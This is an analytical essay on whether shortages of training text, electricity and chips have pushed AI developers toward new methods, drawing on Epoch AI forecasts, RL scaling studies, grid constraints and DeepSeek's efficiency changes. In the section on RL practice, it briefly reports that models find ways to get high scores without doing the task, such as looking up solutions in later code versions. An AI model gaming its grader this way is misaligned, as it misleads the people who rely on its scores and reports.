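Kurzweil's five paradigms all come from one field, and people study that field because it kept growing. If the transistor had never worked, computing would be a small industry and nobody would cite its growth as a law of progress. His sample of 49 "famous" machines also leaves out those that failed. A fair test would include technologies that reached a limit and stayed there.

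Rapid improvement in a technology does not always continue, and passenger aircraft are the obvious example. The DC-3, a propeller airliner that entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles per hour. The Boeing 707 jet of 1958 cruised at about 600. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would cruise at nearly 18,000 miles per hour in 2026, but today's are slightly slower than the 707.

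Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and flying faster than sound takes far more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour from 1976 to 2003, but few people could afford the tickets, many countries banned the sonic boom over land, and supersonic travel did not take over. The turbojet that Constant studied did replace its predecessor, so aviation provides both an example and a counterexample, depending on the period.

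Whether a technology kept improving depends on the measure. Flying became much cheaper and used much less fuel per passenger, but apart from the Concorde years, passengers have not been able to cross the Atlantic any faster since 1958. Similarly, computing kept improving after 2004 in the sense that chips gained more cores. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that kept improving, so for AI, the measure has to be fixed in advance, for example as the length of task that a system can complete.

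One way to avoid selection bias is to start from a list of candidates drawn up before the outcome was known. The chip industry made such a list in January 2004, when its leaders met in Los Angeles to choose how to print the next generations of chips. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004) reported seven major contenders, including electron beams, 157 nm light with and without water, and methods that stamp a pattern onto the wafer. Only two, 193 nm immersion and EUV, became standard for printing the most advanced chips, and EUV took ten years longer than scheduled at the time.

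## Has the shortage of training text produced a replacement?

Most forecasts of AI bottlenecks are too recent to check, but one from 2022 can be checked. Researchers at Epoch AI predicted that language models would use up the world's high-quality text by about 2024. Models have kept improving since then, and developers now put much of their effort into a kind of training that needs very little new text. If the shortage led to this method, the outcome looks like good evidence for the strong claim that a shortage barely delays progress.

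### Why larger training runs need more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens therefore needs about *C* = 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised heavily in 2024, combined this ratio with the formula above to get

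D = √(20C/6)

A run with 100 times more compute therefore needs ten times more text. The formula gives about 13 trillion tokens at 5e25 FLOP and about 400 trillion at 5e28 FLOP.

Many developers go further and "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text because small models are cheaper to run for customers. Overtraining fivefold multiplies the text needed by √5, or about 2.2. Fortune (2024), citing Epoch's research, reported that text use was growing about 2.5-fold a year while compute grew fourfold. The formula alone would predict twofold growth in text, and overtraining may explain the difference.

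### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, which makes some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion, within a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling rounded this to 500 trillion. (Its summary says words, but the calculation is in tokens, and 500 trillion tokens is about 400 trillion words.)

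Much of the web is junk. After removing duplicates, developers can probably use only 10 to 40 percent of the text without making the model noticeably worse, but they can train on that part several times. Taking both into account, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens. The stock grows by at most 10 percent a year, while the largest training datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year.

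Forecasts of when training text would run out have changed a lot. In the first, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected lower-quality text to last until the 2030s.

| Forecast | Usable stock (tokens) | Central date for using it all |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text only | about 10 trillion | 2024 |
| 2024, all public text | about 300 trillion | 2028 |
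| 2024, models overtrained fivefold | about 300 trillion | 2027 |
| 2024, models overtrained 100-fold | about 300 trillion | 2025 |

The 2022 forecast was about right about demand. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the forecast's estimate of all good text. The forecast was wrong about supply, because later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from the same text several times. These findings made the usable stock about 30 times larger. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a stock that size lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for the predicted date of running out moving from 2024 to 2028.

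Developers of the largest models mostly don't publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't say how much of the stock is left in late 2026, but compute gives a rough idea. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 1e26 FLOP to train. A run of that size needs about 18 trillion tokens. Even if it overtrained the model 100-fold, it would need about 180 trillion, well short of the 300 trillion in the stock. Text in a particular field or language may already be scarce, but developers of models this size have not run out of text in general.

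### Using the same text better

Filtering and repetition were also the quickest responses to a possible shortage. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers filtered Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, down to 5 trillion tokens that trained better models than hand-picked collections did. Another found that repeating data could have the same effect as training on 3 to 15 times as much text, though the top of that range takes an impractical number of repeats. Repetition is a good example of a shelved technique because it was already routine elsewhere in machine learning, but language model developers had so much text that they rarely needed it.

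Developers could also make models larger without adding text. Epoch AI calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute at the usual ratio of text to model size, after which improvement would level off.

Having people write more text is impractical at this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

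### Images, video and private messages

The internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. In a 2024 study, Epoch counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens and would allow training runs about ten times larger than text alone allows. With all uncertainties included, Epoch estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP.

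The top of that range depends on optimistic assumptions. It starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion from images and video, doubles the total by 2030, discards 80 percent as low quality and trains models on the rest ten times. It also assumes that images and video are as useful as text, which nobody has shown. A model may get better at describing photographs without getting better at law. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not be enough to prevent a data bottleneck, but Epoch AI wrote in its 2025 report that they might be, if training on them improved the abilities that developers want.

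Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text, but using it would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half and would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Competing companies own the platforms and apps, so no developer could easily use all of the text.

### Text written by models

Models can write their own training text. OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of about 36 trillion a year.

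The best-known objection comes from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, a second on the first one's output, and so on. Each model left out some of the rarer things in its training text, so the next one never saw them, and the mistakes built up, a process the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of differently coloured jackrabbits.

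Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the result depends on discarding the original text after each round. When they kept it and added each generation's output, the models stopped getting worse. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows without limit if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-generation level if all the data is kept.

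The second setup is much closer to what AI companies do, since no developer has a reason to delete its human text. It answers the fear that models will ruin their own training data, but it leaves open whether generated text can replace new human text, because a mixture that does no harm may still improve the model very little.

Generated data has worked best where a computer can check it. For example, a developer can have a model write a thousand programs, run them and keep the ones that work. In a 2024 study, Epoch estimated that generating a dataset good enough for the next model would take about as much compute as training that model, which would double the total compute needed. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so a doubling equals about five months of growth. The estimate is speculative, and making up for scarce text this way increases the need for chips.

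### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes this further. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a set of actions, such as editing files and running code. The model makes many attempts, and a grader, usually an automatic test or another model with a marking scheme, scores each one. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. This happens in a simulated workplace called an environment, such as a copy of a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a travel website.

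Training a model to reason needs little human text. According to Epoch's 2025 report, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-provided tokens to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025, and the model generated trillions of tokens while attempting problems. That is very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one.

Tasks, and the compute spent on them, now fill the role that text used to fill in training. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of each task. If a model makes 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each, and a million tokens cost $15, one task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if it is used in five runs. Mechanize sells such tasks and wants developers to think good ones are worth a high price, and $15 per million tokens is probably more than developers pay to run their own chips. Even at a lower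 price, a badly made task wastes the compute spent on it.

Evidence on how well RL scales is mixed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 hours of chip time and found that performance follows a predictable S-shaped curve whose ceiling depends on the training method. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, was more pessimistic. From OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, he estimated that matching the gain from 10 times more thinking per question would take about 100 times more RL compute, and matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more. Developers could afford the first few tenfold increases because they had been spending so little on RL.

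The gains have continued so far. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that more RL compute was still producing major improvements. They had predicted this six months earlier, so they had some stake in being right, but the companies' spending on RL supports their claim.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL teaches models anything new by letting them try each problem many times. Models with RL training did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts, the same models without it solved as many problems or more. RL seemed to make models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. The study used fairly small open models, and the result may not hold for the much longer training that leading developers now do.

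Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found more practical problems. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in later versions of the code. Maths problems are easy to make and check, but one founder said skill at them transfers less well to other work. A program can also pass a test and still be badly designed. Good tests are hard to write even for experts, and OpenAI dropped a well-known set of coding problems after a check of 138 of them found serious faults in 59.4 percent, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人.

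The move to RL is therefore only a partial paradigm handoff. IBM could stop making bipolar chips once it adopted CMOS, but a model must still learn from a great deal of text before RL works at all. If every attempt at a task fails, the scores give the model nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but the chance is below 1 percent for a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

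### Did the worry about text cause the change?

The order of events is the best evidence about cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself |
| 2022 | OpenAI and Anthropic use RL to make language models more helpful; first forecast that good text will run out |
| 2023 | Researchers report gains from repeated data, filtered web text, and generated maths and code |
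| June 2024 | Epoch moves the central run-out date to 2028 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, trained with RL on maths and coding problems |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |

AI systems were learning from self-generated data before developers worried about a shortage of text, and developers had already built systems for applying RL to language models for other reasons. They still had to combine the two and make them work at scale. According to Epoch's 2025 report, many researchers had expected models to need a better way to use extra thinking time, and RL provided one once the models were large enough. Size mattered because, as the 2 percent calculation illustrates, earlier models probably failed too often to learn much from hard problems, however badly developers needed a substitute for text.

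Text was also plentiful when o1 appeared. The largest known dataset had about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the usable stock. Training on all the text on the indexed web would have required about 30 times more data and, by the 20-to-1 rule, a model 30 times larger. That would have taken about 900 times more compute. Developers could not have bought that many chips in 2024, so chips were the tighter limit.

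But developers may have acted early because they expected a shortage. Epoch's forecasts were well known in the industry, and in 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 percent. In Acemoglu's model, an expected shortage can steer invention before the shortage arrives. The warnings may also have acted like Rosenberg's focusing devices, drawing researchers' attention to the problem before it affected prices.

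Still, text scarcity was probably a minor reason for adopting RL. RL made models much better at maths and programming, which customers pay for, and that would have been reason enough to use it even if the web had been ten times larger. Companies rarely explain why they choose one line of research over another, so this is a judgement based on incentives and timing. If it is right, most of the gain from RL would have come without the shortage, so it is weak evidence of how well AI developers would respond to a shortage that had already begun to hurt them.

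### What developers pay for data

In its 2024 summary, Epoch AI noted that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Comparing the two is therefore a useful test of whether it has.

OpenAI has licensed text from publishers including The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. Some of that money buys protection from copyright lawsuits, so these sums overstate what the text is worth for training. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data in one year and less in later years. That is about 3 percent of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to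 spend on research and development compute in 2026, or 5 percent of the 2025 figure.

Spending on RL tasks looks more like a response to scarcity. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and four to five times the usual price for exclusive use. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. In China, developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work, according to 硅星人. Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese AI developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

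Mercor hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than a year earlier, and about 91 percent came from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), twice its value a year before.

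Data is therefore still a small part of developers' costs, and under Acemoglu's theory, scarcity should encourage invention when that is the case. With data at 5 percent of compute spending, the cost-share condition holds for almost any degree of complementarity, much as it did for rare earths. Tasks and compute seem to be complements, since neither is much use without the other.

So far, though, most of the money has bought more supply. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Some buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. The founders Barber and Denain interviewed said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One said the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could make good enough tasks.

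## Does a shortage of electricity lead to new methods or only to delay?

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first limit AI developers reached, and it has already become much harder to get than text. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch estimates the data centre figures from permits, satellite images of cooling equipment and similar evidence, and thinks about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They exclude cooling and other overheads, which add another 20 to 40 percent.

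In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). A run's power is its compute divided by its length and by the energy efficiency of its chips. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chips become 1.4 times as efficient and runs get 15 percent longer, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, the measured trend was 2.2-fold a year, and the largest runs in 2025 drew a little over 0.1 GW. The forecast covers demand and does not model whether anyone can supply the power.

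At those rates, the largest run in 2028 would draw roughly 1.1 to 2.4 GW. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW by that spring, nearly enough for the top of the range if all of it went to that run. No site on Epoch's list could yet power a 4 GW run.

### Where developers have to wait

Before a power plant or a large user joins an American grid, the grid's operator simulates how it would change power flows at peak times and decides which lines and substations need upgrading. The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes for the same project in several places. Developers have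 withdrawn 72 percent of all requests since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies for projects further back in the queue. In October 2025, pending requests to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 GW, although demand on that grid had never exceeded 86 GW.

Utilities may supply power later than they promised. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because they cannot get the equipment. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Utility Dive reported that Siemens Energy had orders for 69 GW of turbines in the summer of 2026 and expected to deliver 15 or 16 GW that year, a rate at which it would need more than four years to fill them. Its American rival GE Vernova had a backlog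 of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, are also scarce. Large ones take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the biggest, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect American supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027 and the shortage to become acute by 2030. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, according to Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026).

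A developer can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but then it needs an air permit. Under federal rules, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year goes through a long review with public comment. The permit can take a year or more even in the fastest states, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026). xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, which let turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit.

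### Why the price of electricity hardly matters

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. OpenAI's Abilene site will cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 GW, according to Works in Progress. At full power all year, it would use about 10.5 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $630 million a year, or about 7 percent of the total if the equipment lasts five years. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 7 percent to the total cost.

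Delay can cost far more than building a power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, and that the equipment can earn $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use AI models. That revenue would cover the plant's cost in about 20 days. This is a best case, because chips that train models or run experiments earn nothing directly, and three months earlier Ontiveros and colleagues had put the revenue in the tens of billions. But even $10 billion a year would cover the cost in six months.

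AI companies can therefore outbid almost everyone. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in August that demand from data centres had led other turbine buyers to postpone their decisions. Trapnell reports that utilities have to bid against data centre developers for transformers, and that households pay part of the cost through their bills. So some of the new supply for AI is equipment that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

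The low cost share also gives developers little reason to save electricity. In Kennedy's and Acemoglu's theories, inputs that make up a larger share of costs attract more invention, and chips that used 10 percent less power would cut the total cost of the Abilene site by only 0.7 percent. The incentive is much stronger at a site that cannot get more power, where the same saving would let the owner run 11 percent more chips. But it weakens once the owner can buy more power elsewhere. If a new plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt, permanently saving a gigawatt is worth roughly that plus the cost of fuel, even to a company that could earn many times more from the chips.

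### More power plants

Most of the response has been to build power plants next to data centres. When xAI's first Memphis site opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted binding orders for 75 GW of generating equipment for AI sites like this, including about 20 GW from the second quarter. They expected only about 3 GW of American data centre capacity to be running on its own power by the end of the year.

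As the wait for large turbines grew, developers turned to other machines. OpenAI's 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas-fuelled piston engines of 4.25 MW each. Google plans 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, with much less air pollution. The number of manufacturers with off-grid data centre orders of several hundred megawatts rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Engineers have built gas engines since the 19th century, and fuel cells flew on spacecraft in the 1960s, so developers were using existing technology on a new scale.

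Developers also accepted lower reliability. They traditionally designed data centres to be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta's target for many of its AI data centres is 99 percent, which allows up to 88 hours, and these centres have no backup generators. Matching the old reliability without the grid would have been extremely expensive, so the lower target made on-site power much more practical.

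Nuclear power has added less. Constellation Energy agreed in 2024 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the electricity to Microsoft, and Google later made a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. These two and the Palisades plant in Michigan, which is also reopening, would together supply a little over 2 GW, about as much as Microsoft's Wisconsin campus could use. Few other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

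Companies can build solar panels and batteries quickly, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of each per year. But they estimate that all new sources together add only about 15 GW a year that grid operators can rely on when supply is tightest. Solar panels in one region produce most of their power at the same hours, so each new one helps less. Four-hour batteries also help less once the remaining shortages last longer than four hours. A data centre without a grid connection that drew 1 GW around the clock from solar power would need about 4 GW of panels, if they average a quarter of their maximum output, and around 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through an ordinary night. It would need more of both to get through cloudy weeks.

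### Using idle capacity and several sites

Grids have a lot of spare capacity outside peak hours. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress. In the best-known estimate of how much new demand this could supply, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could serve another 76 GW if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, at the times when the grid is most strained. Cuts of 1 percent would make room for 126 GW. The researchers compared demand with generating capacity and didn't check whether each power line could carry the extra load.

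Ontiveros and colleagues find much less spare capacity, close to zero in 2026 and negative by 2027, because they count only what a grid could supply at its worst moments. The two estimates are compatible, and the difference between them is largely the value of flexibility. A cut of 0.25 percent equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. A company that waits one year for an uninterrupted supply loses as much computing time as it would lose in 400 years of such cuts.

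The main obstacle seems to be the rules. Planners assume that AI sites all draw full power at once, and no system rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce, according to *Power Access for AI* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Texas has begun to change this. By May 2026 it had approved two projects in which a data centre takes power from an existing plant next door but must cut its use or switch to backup when the grid needs the plant's output.

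Developers can also split a training run among sites. In the standard method, each site processes part of the text, and the sites combine their adjustments to the model's parameters at every step. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model with about 40 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, one set of adjustments is about 650 trillion bits. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI expected that companies could build links of 4 to 20 quadrillion bits a second between sites by 2030. The slowest of these would carry one set in about 0.16 seconds. Epoch AI estimated that a run using such links could draw on 2 to 45 GW, compared with 1 to 5 GW at a single location.

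Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and in 2025 Microsoft connected its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites with a dedicated fibre network for the same purpose. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, needs much less bandwidth because each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. It adapts a 2016 technique for training models on people's phones, so it is closer to a shelved technique than to a new idea. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train a model across three continents over the internet, with about 1/300 of the compute used for GPT-4.

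The move to reinforcement learning makes it easier to spread training across sites. Much of the compute is used to generate attempts at tasks, which each site can do without constant contact with the others. It only has to send back the text and receive an updated model from time to time. Developers adopted reinforcement learning for other reasons, so this is a lucky side effect.

### Have chips become more efficient any faster?

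In 2024 Epoch estimated that chips' energy efficiency was improving 1.28-fold a year. Its 2025 work with EPRI gave 1.26-fold for a broad set of chips and 1.4-fold for the leading AI chips. The 1.4-fold figure covers a different group of chips, so it is not evidence that improvement has sped up. Nvidia's published specifications for 16-bit arithmetic allow a more direct comparison.

| Chip | Announced | Trillion operations per second | Power (watts) | Operations per second per watt | Yearly improvement |
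|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 trillion | |
| H100 | March 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 trillion | 1.38× |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 trillion | 1.26× |

On this measure, improvement slowed a little. The B200 does better with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but developers were already moving to lower precision to save memory and time. The comparison is a poor test of induced innovation because chips take several years to design and Nvidia had mostly finished the B200 before power became scarce. The first chips that could reflect the shortage are only now reaching customers.

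Better cooling offers a smaller gain. A site that cut its overhead from 40 percent of the power its computers use to 20 percent could run 17 percent more chips on the same supply. Removing the remaining overhead would add another 20 percent, and no further gain from cooling would be possible.

### Is America's power problem overstated?

Epoch AI argued in late 2025 that power was unlikely to hold back American AI, mainly because developers could afford expensive ways of getting it quickly. By contrast, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the main limit on American computing capacity. An analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) in March that utilities could not build fast enough and that companies were starting to concentrate on existing projects instead of continually adding new ones.

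The most widely quoted evidence of delay is a February forecast by the research firm Sightline Climate. It predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the large data centres due in 2026 would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. Only 5 GW of the 16 GW planned worldwide was under construction, according to Latitude Media (2026).

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that many of the missing projects were never realistic. They count from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. In six months, their forecast of what large cloud companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and a stable forecast doesn't show that the buildings will be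 finished. But the criticism of Sightline's prediction seems right, since a press release about a site with no equipment on order is weak evidence about the power supply. Sightline's record for 2025, when 26 percent of the 110 projects due that year were late, is better evidence.

Some delays have causes other than a shortage of electricity. The cloud company Nebius and its builder promised 100 MW in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December, mostly because suppliers delivered late and installation took longer than planned.

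The New Mexico site that Oracle is building for OpenAI is a clearer case of a power delay. The project applied for permits for two separate gas plants, proposing to limit each to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. This solved the pollution problem in weeks, but the site still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029.

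The largest sites show no slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the biggest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, the biggest site's electrical power grew about 2.3-fold a year, close to the earlier trend for training runs. But the owners of those sites secured much of their power and equipment when waits were shorter, and most turbines ordered in 2026 will arrive in 2029 or later.

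## Does a shortage of chips make AI developers more inventive?

AI developers spend far more on chips than on data or electricity, and the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate from October 2026. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips shows up in its sales.

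If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the share of new chips each one needs will double every year. At that rate, a share of 1 percent would grow to 32 percent in five years. Epoch AI concluded that for scaling to continue, the whole build-out of computing power would have to speed up, although companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on it.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottleneck in 2025 was high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to a processor, rather than the processors themselves. In 2026 phone and computer makers ran short of memory too. The market researcher IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of all memory capacity. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December, IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent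 in 2026 and phone shipments to fall about 14 percent.

The effect of a chip shortage is hard to measure when it affects every developer, because there is no unaffected group for comparison. American export controls make comparison easier because they restrict some developers more than others, starting with limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, until the United States banned that too in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. V3 came close to the best American models on many tests and apparently cost much less to train, so many people took it as proof that shortages make developers more inventive.

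### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek made four main changes. The first two appeared in V2, an earlier model from 2024, and the others in V3.

V2 and V3 are mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts, and every token also uses one shared expert, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.7e24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of GPT-4's total.

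DeepSeek also trained its models to compress the key-value cache, the record of earlier tokens that attention uses so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. The chip has to read this cache constantly, and reading it soon takes longer than the arithmetic. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 can handle, the cache takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

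Most developers then trained with 16-bit numbers. V3 did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory double the speed. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a test in which an H800 chip made errors of up to nearly 2 percent when multiplying large tables of 8-bit numbers, because it rounded its running totals too coarsely. To reduce such errors, DeepSeek's code moves the totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 numbers. It also scales small blocks of numbers separately, so that one extreme value doesn't spoil the rest. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version.

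The last change was custom communication code. A mixture of experts creates a lot of traffic, because the experts a token needs may be on different chips. The H800 exchanges data with other chips in its server at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 for the H100. Without special measures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that each chip computes on one batch while it sends data for another. They limited each token to experts in at most four of eight servers, which can halve the traffic between servers. They also wrote low-level code that reserves 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

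| Change | Resource it saves | Size of the saving | Did the H800 have less of it than the H100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | About a tenth of the FLOP per token of Llama 3.1 405B | No |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory | 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 | No |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | Up to half of each | No |
| Custom communication | Bandwidth between chips | Up to half the traffic between servers, and most of the waiting | Yes |

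Only the communication work responds directly to the limits that the controls placed on each chip. The other three save resources that every developer wants to save.

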